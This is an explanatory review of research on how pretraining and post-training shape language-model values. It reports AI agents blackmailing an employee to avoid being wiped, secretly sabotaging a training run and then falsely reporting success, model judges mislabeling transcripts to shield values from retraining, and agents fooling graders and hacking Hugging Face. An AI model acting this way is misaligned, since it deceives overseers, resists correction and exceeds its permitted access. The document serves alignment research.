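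Suppose a model initially treats the assistant as 98 per cent likely to be a conscientious programmer and 2 per cent likely to be a saboteur. The conscientious programmer leaves a security hole in one program out of 100, and the saboteur in one out of two. By Bayes's rule, one training example of insecure code makes the two characters about equally likely, and a second raises the probability of the saboteur to 98 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, both characters would have supplied it, so the odds would not have changed.

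This would explain why fine-tuning on insecure code can lead a model to express a wish to harm people, and why Jose and Stastny's models did not become worse in general when they had permission to cheat. Anthropic compares permission to a school play, in which a child praised for playing a bully learns to act rather than to bully.

Several other experiments fit the theory. In one, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They gave it no examples of German responses, but it answered in German when they told it to respond as Pangolin. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, also said that the United States has 38 states, as though the assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

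Assistants also say things that no developer would have rewarded. When asked why humans crave sugar, a Claude model wrote about "our ancestors". Another, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model said the goal was to make paperclips, a standard aim of dangerous machines in writing about AI. Post-training seems unlikely to have taught it that answer.

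Some evidence comes from the activity inside networks, which researchers can separate into features that each respond to a particular kind of content. In versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned, one feature controlled the misbehaviour more strongly than any other, and it also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found a direction in network activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant. The same direction exists in models without post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

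Anthropic cautions that features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may mostly find features that support the theory. Post-training creates some new features, though in one comparison they made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

The largest doubt is whether the character accounts for everything the system does. Anthropic describes a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it resembles an alien creature that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism for switching characters. If developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to lie, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, no character would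 be lying, but the user would still be deceived. Training can change which character appears, as it did when Barzdukas and colleagues' model came to answer only as the character that earned reward.

One experiment counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view. The researchers wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, which it does not. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before post-training, the network gave each result about half the time across many versions of the test. On the strictest view, the network is a pure predictor playing the assistant, so it should have had no reason to favour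 heads in a user's message. The assistant's preferences may have affected everything the network writes, or the network may have acquired preferences itself. Anthropic does not think the result settles which explanation is right.

The theory is also hard to refute. Anthropic suggests that when an assistant says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or contradicts itself about whether 3 plus 5 is 8, the network is trying to portray a competent character and failing. That is plausible, but it means that behavior unlike any human's does not automatically count against the theory. A test would need an independent way to tell whether the network is portraying the character badly or pursuing a different goal.

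The theory's future accuracy is also uncertain. Networks that start with random weights can learn superhuman chess by reinforcement alone, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a human character. Much longer post-training could produce more goal-directed behaviour in language models that does not depend on such a character. Anthropic did not notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but it based this on impression rather than measurement.

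### The same examples after different documents

If training examples are evidence about a character, what a model has already learned about that character should affect what it infers from them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this using training examples about cheese.

Researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of invented documents about an assistant. One set explained the assistant's cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained them by attachment to American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things or American things, or just from a taste in cheese.

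The first copy then preferred more affordable items in art, transport and fashion, which the conversations had not covered. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents without the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations and the documents each contributed. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times.

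Langosco and colleagues' agent chose a yellow gem over a red line because of the network's own tendencies, since its training was consistent with either choice. In the cheese experiment, the researchers resolved a similar ambiguity themselves by supplying an explanation in advance. A family could likewise explain its reasons to the household assistant. Months of examples in which it leaves letters shut might teach it only to leave envelopes alone, but if it already knew that the reason was privacy, it might also leave a diary unread.

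It may be easier to use documents to give a habit a meaning than to change the meaning it already has. A preference for cream cheese meant very little until the documents gave it a meaning, whereas Jose and Stastny's documents apparently did not undo the bad associations that cheating already had. If this is right, developers should not expect a short text to make conduct seem acceptable when most human writing condemns it.

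### When preference training changes opinions

Fine-tuning can also change a model's opinions when nobody intended it to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models with 3 to 8 billion weights through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to express support, opposition or neutrality. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 per cent.

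After fine-tuning on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the smallest Llama model's average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. The same model became hardly more neutral after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues then sampled relevant examples from both datasets and found that 72.3 per cent of those in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca expressed support. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

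Preference optimisation came next, with two widely used datasets and three algorithms. It usually changed the models' stances much less, mainly because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take the same position and differ in length, tone or style.

The mathematics of direct preference optimisation shows why this matters. Treat the probability of an answer as

π(answer) = π(stance) × π(wording | stance).

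The algorithm tries to increase the difference

log π(preferred answer) − log π(rejected answer)

compared with the model it started from. If both answers support immigration, log π(support) appears in both terms and cancels. Only the wording is left for training to change. If one answer supports immigration and the other opposes it, the difference includes log π(support) − log π(oppose), and training changes the stance directly. In a real network the same weights affect both stance and wording, so the cancellation is not exact.

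To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as better, direct preference optimisation raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. The model moved only part of the way towards opposing it when they marked the opposing answers as better, because it already rarely opposed immigration after fine-tuning and the algorithm kept it near that starting point.

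The other two algorithms had weaker effects on the same pairs. Proximal policy optimisation, an older reinforcement learning method, changed support by 0.02 at most, because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes. The third algorithm, SimPO, raised support by 0.15. It mostly stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a fixed margin.

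Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of ordinary preference data as minimal, but some of their own results show a larger effect. Support on climate change rose by 0.20 with proximal policy optimisation and by 0.27 with SimPO. Their finding also covers only opinions on public questions, and preference training can affect other behaviour. OLMo 3's sycophancy, for example, more than doubled during preference training. A neutral answer about immigration may also reflect a habit of avoiding the subject, copied from GPT-3.5, more than a commitment to neutrality.

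### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Real training data contains conflicting opinions in unequal amounts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, examined how these affect a model. They took American opinion survey questions for which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. There were 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for people with more and less education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everybody else.

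For each comparison, they rewrote half of the questions in 25 different ways and attached one group's answer or the other's. The first group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, which made eleven mixtures. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights in five ways, all of which began with supervised fine-tuning. One used only that, and the other four added direct preference optimisation, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both in either order. In GRPO, a model produces several answers to the same question, and the algorithm scores each one against the average of the batch.

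If a model gives the first group's answer to *n*₁ questions and the second group's to *n*₂, its agreement with the first group is

A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

A model amplifies an imbalance when *A* is further from one half than the training proportion was, in the same direction. For example, if Democrats supplied 70 per cent of the training answers and the model gives the Democratic answer to 82 questions and the Republican answer to 18, *A* is 0.82 and the amplification is 0.82 − 0.70, or 12 percentage points.

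On questions covered in training, every model amplified the imbalance in its data in every comparison. The amplification, averaged over all five paths, ranged from 5.5 to 14.2 points. The maximum possible over the mixtures that Liu and colleagues averaged is 25 points, so most of these models moved about halfway from the balance in their data to complete one-sidedness.

The scoring could explain part of this amplification, because counting only a model's most likely answer turns a slight preference into a definite choice. But the amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the probabilities of all the answers, although the ranking of the training paths may change with this measure. Letting the models reason before they answered brought agreement close to the mixture in the data, but it did not stop them from learning the majority's opinions.

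On questions that training had not covered, the models still leaned towards the group that supplied more of the answers, but almost always by less than the data did. Opinions on some questions therefore carried over to others, in a weaker form.

The order of training affected how easily a preference could be removed. Liu and colleagues started with eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and tried to bring each back to 0.5. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of answers achieved this from any starting point. Direct preference optimisation on a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers.

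No mixture could restore the balance in some of the copies whose paths included GRPO. A likely reason is that GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of different answers, here eight at a time. If a copy gives the Democratic answer to a question one time in 100, the chance that at least one of the eight is Democratic is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 per cent. In the other 92 per cent of batches, all the answers agree and earn nearly the same reward, so the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from.

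Models with the same opinions at the end of training could also differ in how firmly they kept them. Liu and colleagues pushed each finished model towards the other party's answers and counted how many of its answers flipped. These are the results for models that ended up on the Democratic side after two stages of training:

| Side after the first stage | Flipped when told to ignore earlier instructions | Flipped when researchers scaled back the last training stage |
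|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

All of these models would have looked Democratic in a survey. The models that had once been Republican were the hardest to move with a prompt, but they reverted most when the researchers weakened the last stage of training. This is partly expected, because weakening the last stage brings back what came before it. The effect of further training was less predictable. After three stages, fine-tuning on Republican answers flipped 83 per cent of answers in models that had started as Republican and 28 per cent in models that had always been Democratic. All these figures come from one small model and one political comparison.

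Opinions also passed from one model to another through answers to unrelated questions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, which tested common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, and then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller model leaned towards the opinions of the model whose answers it was trained on, though none of the questions asked for an opinion. A developer who uses one model's mathematics answers to train another may therefore pass on values without knowing it.

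### Conduct with and without reasons

A model's answers to an opinion survey have no consequences for it. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent can do something unethical to protect itself or its goal. In the best-known scenario, a model handles email at a fictional company and has a goal such as serving American interests. It learns from the messages that an employee called Kyle is about to have it wiped, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or blackmail him. Models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail. In other scenarios, the model can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

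In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model relied on what it had learned about AI in pretraining and treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, as the persona selection model would predict.

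Their first remedy was to train on conduct alone. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant in similar situations and kept only those in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent, a small gain given that the training used thousands of examples that closely resembled the test.

They then had the model write new responses under extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to people, and deleted those instructions before training. These assistants also refused, but they said more about why. One declined to alter performance data because that would falsify a record, and planned to object openly to the flawed measure used to judge it. Training on the best set of these responses reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent.

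Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The experiment supports this but does not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the extra instructions could also have changed which values the responses expressed, for example by making the assistant defer to people rather than only explain its actions more fully. The result does not depend on training the model's hidden thoughts, because the reasons appeared in the visible responses and the researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning.

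In a more controlled comparison, Li and colleagues wrote three documents containing the same five rules for an assistant. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, added many detailed sub-rules. They trained two Qwen models on material about each document and then on examples of good conduct. Both the explanations and the sub-rules reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone.

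Explanations worked best against a fault in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. The older Qwen model did this in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with sub-rules and 2 per cent with explanations. For the newer model, the rate fell from 6 per cent with the bare rules to 2 per cent with sub-rules and zero with explanations. The case for explanations is strongest where a model has room to reinterpret a rule.

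In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained models on documents that explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, then on examples of good conduct in simple conversations. Misconduct in the agentic tests fell from 68 to 5 per cent for one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54 to 7 per cent for another. Training on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48 and 14 per cent. But with much more of this training, the second model did about as well without the documents, so the documents may mainly reduce the amount of data needed.

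### Advice, stories and a written constitution

A model that does well on a test after training on similar situations may have learned only how to handle those situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user, not the AI, faces the ethical problem. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice that follows Claude's constitution. The assistant never acts as an agent and has nothing of its own at stake.

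Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent. (*Teaching Claude Why* gives the figure as zero in its introduction, but its later comparisons imply 1 per cent.) Training on responses to scenarios like those in the test took about 85 million tokens to achieve the same result. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated check of its behaviour.

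In the last step of preparing the training responses, a Claude model rewrote each one to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than before any of this training, so the unusual subject does not explain the effect by itself. The content of the advice evidently mattered a great deal, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better reasons and how much from better conclusions.

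Kutasov and colleagues found that fiction also helped. They trained models on invented documents about the constitution, together with stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and showed how the character set boundaries or stayed calm. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. The researchers do not know whether the stories' attention to psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

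The improvement persisted when Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This was a favourable test because the reward encouraged the same kind of conduct. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded, as MacDiarmid and colleagues' models did.

### Which stage has the most influence

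Later training seems to change the behavior its examples cover and leave much of the rest unchanged. This may explain why Tice and colleagues found that the effects of pretraining lasted through post-training, while Bhatia and colleagues found that a short period of fine-tuning quickly set a model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained many answers on the topics they tested, whereas Tice and colleagues' post-training hardly dealt with an AI that seeks power or deceives its developers. The diagnosis of Claude 4's blackmail is similar in that training on conversations had taught the model little about acting as an agent.

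If this is right, no single stage is the source of a model's values. A household assistant might get its manner of speaking from fine-tuning and its reaction to being replaced from novels in its pretraining data. The cheese experiment also shows that the stages interact, because identical examples taught different values to models with different preparation. It may therefore make no sense to divide a value into a share from pretraining and a share from post-training.

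The evidence is uneven. Tice, Bhatia and Liu worked with models of at most 8 billion weights, which are far less capable than the systems companies sell. The best evidence about a commercial assistant comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, the company that makes it, and used the company's own tests. They call for other laboratories to replicate the work, and warn that a score of zero does not rule out harmful conduct that the tests miss. Li and colleagues also worked with Anthropic, but they used models from other developers and released their code, which makes their results easier to check.

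The agentic tests come closer than surveys to measuring whether a model holds a value, because behaving well in them means accepting a loss. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining had ended before the blackmail scenario became public, so the scenario could not have been in their pretraining data. A model might still recognise the emails as a test.

Kutasov and colleagues also report a result that bears on the difference between representing a value and holding it. After training on the constitution, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. The gap remained after further training on good answers about values and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. They interpret it as a sign that the model has not fully taken on the character it learned about.

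## Whether acquired values survive later training and new situations

Developers usually keep training an assistant after it has learned to behave well. Suppose the household assistant has learned not to open letters, and its developers then train it to run errands faster, using a program that checks only whether it finished each errand. Opening a letter sometimes helps it finish, so this training may weaken its respect for privacy even though nobody intends that.

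*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how quickly this would happen. In the paper, "socialisation" means an agent's learning from rewards that reflect human judgments, and a "sandbox" is an environment where an automated scorer rewards only finished tasks.

### Copies that succeed or fail together

The model follows a population of copies of one agent. Each generation has four steps:

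1. Every copy meets the same situation, in which finishing a task would break a rule of conduct.
2. A share *f* of the copies does the task, and the rest keep the rule.
3. People reward the task with probability *p*, and otherwise they reward keeping the rule. Their verdict is the same for every copy.
4. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* copies in the next generation. The others leave none.

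Developers and customers already select agents in roughly this way. A training loop may keep the instances that scored well and drop the rest, and a customer may give the next job to the instance that completed the last one.

A verdict for the task multiplies the population by *m* × *f*, and a verdict for the rule multiplies it by *m* × (1 − *f*). Because growth compounds, the long-run rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

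G(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The slope of this function is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero only when f = p. The population therefore grows fastest when its copies take each action as often as people reward that action.

In Brennan and colleagues' example, people reward the task 80 per cent of the time. Suppose that each rewarded copy leaves two copies, and that ten generations bring eight verdicts for the task and two for the rule. A population that starts at size 1 then ends up as follows:

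| Share of copies doing the task | How often one copy earns reward | Population after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

With an 80/20 split, a copy's chance of reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. A copy that always does the task has a higher chance, 80 per cent, but a population of only such copies dies out at the first verdict for the rule. The split protects the population because some copies are rewarded under either verdict.

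This advantage depends on the copies sharing one verdict. If each copy faced a separate verdict, the population would grow fastest by always doing the task. If all copies shared one verdict in half of the generations, the best share would be 88 per cent.

The same result applies to absolute rules. If people never reward the assistant for opening a letter, *p* is zero, and the fastest-growing population never opens one. If people reward it for doing so one time in five, perhaps because they are in a hurry, the fastest-growing population opens letters at the same rate.

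### Three ways to settle the conflict

Designers rarely know how often people will reward each action, so Brennan and colleagues compare three policies a designer might use. The test environment has 144 situations, each with task stakes, which measure how valuable the task is, and conduct stakes, which measure how much the rule matters. Both range from 0.25 to 3. In the 60 situations with conduct stakes of 2 or more, people never reward the task.

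A task-only policy, which always does the task, grows faster in a sandbox than any other policy, but among people its population lasts 1.6 generations on average. A high score in a sandbox is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will fare where conduct matters too.

A fixed-weight policy does the task with probability

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_T × task stakes − θ_C × conduct stakes))),

where the designer chooses the weights θ_T and θ_C in advance. The best weights for this environment are 2.18 and 2.98. Take a situation with conduct stakes of 2.5, in which people never reward the task. The policy does the task about 0.5 per cent of the time when the task stakes are 1, 29 per cent when they are 3, and more than 99 per cent when they are 6. The rule has a price, which here is about 3.4, and above that price the agent breaks it more often than not. An assistant with such a policy would leave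 a letter shut to save a minute but open it to catch the last plumber before a holiday. A designer could avoid this by setting the task weight to zero, but the agent would then do the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

A learned policy keeps a count for each situation. After *n* verdicts, *k* of them for the task, the share of copies that do the task is

f = (α + k) / (α + β + n),

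where α and β describe the starting disposition. Setting both to 1 gives a uniform prior, under which half of the copies do the task before any experience. The stakes do not appear in the formula, so a bigger prize cannot buy a violation. After 20,000 generations, or about 139 verdicts in each situation, this policy loses only 0.005 units of growth per generation against the best possible, while the best fixed weights lose 0.074. It needs about 1,260 generations to overtake the fixed weights, however, and in a situation it has never met it falls back on one half.

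The environment suits the learned policy because it contains an abrupt rule that no fixed weighting of the stakes can follow. Brennan and colleagues claim an advantage only over the policies they compared. They also point out that a reward model fitted to human comparisons can represent far more flexible compromises than two fixed weights can, so their criticism of fixed weights does not apply directly to how developers train language models.

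### How quickly a sandbox undoes a lesson

We can use the counting rule to calculate how long the lesson about letters would last. With a uniform prior, if people reward the assistant's copies 100 times for leaving letters shut and never for opening them, the share that opens letters is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. If the copies then move to a sandbox that rewards only finished errands, the share rises to (1 + 25)/(2 + 125) = 26/127, or about 20 per cent, after 25 rewards for opening letters. After 100 such rewards, it is 101/202, or one half.

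Reversing the lesson takes as many rewards as teaching it did, but violations begin long before the reversal is complete. If an inspector checks one randomly chosen copy at each encounter, the inspector is more likely than not to see a violation within the first 12 encounters.

| Rewards for conduct before the sandbox | Sandbox rewards until a first violation is likely | Sandbox rewards until half the copies break the rule |
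|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 100 | 12 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 1,000 |

The time to a first violation grows only with the square root of the earlier training, because the share of copies that break the rule is already rising while the inspector checks. Running many copies shortens this time further. With 100 copies, each with a 1/102 chance of opening a letter, the chance that at least one opens a letter at the first encounter is 1 − (101/102)¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A company running thousands of copies could see regular violations of a rule that its agent has learned well by ordinary standards.

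All this assumes that old verdicts count as much as new ones. Brennan and colleagues also consider a learner that forgets, moving a fixed fraction λ of the way towards each new verdict. If λ is 0.1 and the learner has had unlimited training in leaving letters shut, the share that opens them after *n* sandbox rewards is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 47 per cent after six rewards and 52 per cent after seven. No amount of earlier training can delay the reversal any further. But forgetting helps when people change their minds, since a family that starts to want its letters opened will not have to outweigh years of contrary experience.

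Language models may be more like the learner that forgets, since a second round of fine-tuning rebalanced the political answers of Liu and colleagues' models. However, the better conduct that Kutasov and colleagues taught Claude lasted through reinforcement learning, though that training was not the kind that a sandbox provides.

### Building a rule in

An agent that learns by counting verdicts never completely stops breaking a rule. Over 139 encounters in which people always reward keeping the rule, an agent that starts from a uniform prior breaks it 4.5 times on average. The designer can reduce this by giving the agent a stronger prior, as though it had already seen 10,000 verdicts for the rule. The expected number of violations then falls to 0.014, but after 100 real verdicts for the rule, reversing the disposition in a sandbox would take about 10,100 rewards for breaking it. An infinitely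 strong prior is a prohibition that the agent never breaks and that later training cannot change.

A prohibition is dangerous if the designer is wrong. Suppose people actually want the task done in 5 per cent of cases. A population that never does it dies out after 20 encounters on average. A very strong prior is hardly safer when the population is small. A deployment of 100 copies that starts with the 10,000 imagined verdicts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving 139 encounters, compared with 92 per cent under the uniform prior.

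These penalties are so harsh because, in the model, a copy that refuses a rewarded task has no offspring. If a household robot refused to open a letter, the family would more likely complain than return the robot. Brennan and colleagues show that if copies that refuse can still have some offspring, the best policy may be to follow the rule strictly even though people occasionally reward breaking it. An agent could then obey the rule without exception until the evidence against it passed a threshold. This seems to describe most rules in a home or an office better than either extreme does.

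Telling a language model never to do something is also not a prohibition in this sense, because the model may still do it with small probability. A locked letterbox would be a real prohibition for the household assistant.

### The same test on small neural networks

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the environment of 144 situations. Some learned to predict which action people would reward, while others learned by reinforcement to repeat whatever had earned them reward. Each kind came in two versions, one trained only on the latest verdict and the other on samples from its whole history. All went through 20,000 generations of human rewards and then 3,000 in a sandbox.

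The table gives each network's chance of breaking a rule that people never rewarded it for breaking. The first figure is the chance after sandbox training, and the second is the chance before it, in situations with task stakes twice as high as any the network had encountered.

| Network | After the sandbox | With unfamiliar, higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts rewards, whole history | 12% | 9% |
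| Predicts rewards, latest verdict only | over 97% | 8% |
| Repeats rewarded actions, whole history | 0% | 69% |
| Repeats rewarded actions, latest verdict only | 100% | 83% |

The reinforced network that trained on its whole history never broke the rule in the sandbox, but it would have broken it most of the time once the stakes were high enough. Evidently, a value can survive further training without carrying over to new situations, so developers have to check for each separately. The failure resembles that of the agent that ran past the coin, because nothing in training had distinguished an absolute rule from one that gives way to a large enough prize.

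The researchers tried to help one prediction network by giving it an extra input that marked the situations in which people never reward the task, but the input made the results worse. When the stakes were higher and unfamiliar, the network broke the rule 43 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the same network without the extra input.

Networks trained on their whole history kept learning from old human feedback while they were in the sandbox. By the end, about 87 per cent of the history they sampled from still came from people. A developer could do something similar by mixing examples of good conduct into every later stage of training. But training on old data also preserves bad lessons. When the sandbox came first, the prediction network trained on its whole history still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 generations of human rewards.

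### Socialised towards what?

Brennan and colleagues stress that an agent learns whatever conduct its environment rewards, good or bad, so badly chosen or manipulated rewards would socialise it towards bad conduct just as effectively. Their model assumes that the agent cannot influence the verdict, so it leaves out the possibility that the agent might flatter the judge, tamper with the scorer or ask the family what they want. They have not tested a language model, but they propose an experiment that would.

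Because the model tracks only how often copies take each action, it also makes the same prediction for an assistant that cares about privacy and one that wants approval. Yet their developers would expect the two to behave differently in an unmonitored sandbox. The calculation is therefore best read as a description of how habits fade, and the motive behind a habit might make it fade faster or more slowly.

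### New scenarios for deployed models

Experiments on commercial models are less tidy, but they involve systems that people use. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenario that Kutasov and colleagues studied. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures. They ran models as agents in invented workplaces, with an automated auditor playing the people, and then measured how often each failure recurred.

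In one scenario, an agent on a research project at an AI company objects to the team's plan to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the project lead overrules the agent. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, secretly replaced the file that controlled the removal with one full of zeros, so that the training would change nothing. It then reported that the training had succeeded, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

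A second scenario puts the agent on the laptop of a company founder who has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide it from investors. A third has the agent discover that its company is about to publish a misleading safety result. These are the numbers of runs, out of 20 for each model in each scenario, in which some of the models misbehaved:

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the research | Openly interfered without permission | Tampered with the founder's records | Sent confidential information outside |
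|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A model's behavior in one scenario is a poor guide to its behavior in another. DeepSeek V4 never secretly sabotaged the research but tampered with the founder's records every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with those records but interfered with the research in more than half of its runs. Even within the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 altered the files in some runs, refused in others, and in others warned the investors from the founder's laptop without permission.

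Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a ranking. They developed the scenarios by repeatedly adjusting them against particular models, so a low figure may only mean that nobody found a version that would have produced violations in that model. With only 20 runs, a model with no violations could still have a true rate as high as 16 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. All the scenarios were fictional and designed to provoke violations. The results show that values which hold in familiar tests can fail in situations nobody trained for, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

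### When a model protects its values from training

A value might also survive because the model interferes with the training that would remove it. Lynch and colleagues found signs of this when they had models judge other models' conduct. Each judge read a transcript in which a Claude model had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as an order to help with political surveillance. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the judge that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse such instructions.

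Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would lead to training against the behaviour, the rate fell to 16.7 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. The transcripts and the correct answers had not changed, so the judges were responding to the label's effect on training. One judge objected in its written reasoning that an accurate label would push future models to obey orders blindly.

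A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model stopped giving a usable label, which Anthropic's constitution permits. Offering an explicit option to decline also helped. Even then, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7 per cent. Models from other companies made this mistake far less often, but the transcripts concerned values that particularly influence Claude models, and nobody searched as hard for values that would influence the others.

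Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models say they dislike futures in which their values change. Here, models acted on such a preference, at least on behalf of other models. Many people would agree with the judges about surveillance, but a developer who had trained in a mistaken value would meet the same resistance when trying to correct it. The developer might not find out, because developers increasingly use models to produce the labels that would reveal the problem. The persistence of values is as much of a risk here as a mistaken prohibition is in Brennan and colleagues' model.

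### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents put much of their effort into understanding or fooling the program that graded them, and that the attack grew out of this effort. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

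The agents did not all behave alike. Brennan and colleagues note that the investigation also documented refusals, restraint, and help that brought no benefit to the agents who gave it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, despite their many attempts to deceive the grader.

An agent whose training had rewarded finishing tasks by any means might well act like this. The incident is therefore consistent with the sandbox result, but Brennan and colleagues say it does not establish how the agents came to behave as they did. The agents came from more than one model. An internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, and outsiders do not know what its training rewarded. The refusals are also evidence against the idea that sandbox training erases every other disposition.

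### Better results on alignment tests

Developers' own reports about recent models are more favourable. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released up to then. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing hidden goals, though it sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, because Mythos Preview was more capable and worked with less supervision.

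After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's tests found that the model was more likely to stay within its authorised scope than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that developers can strengthen a disposition by training for it directly.

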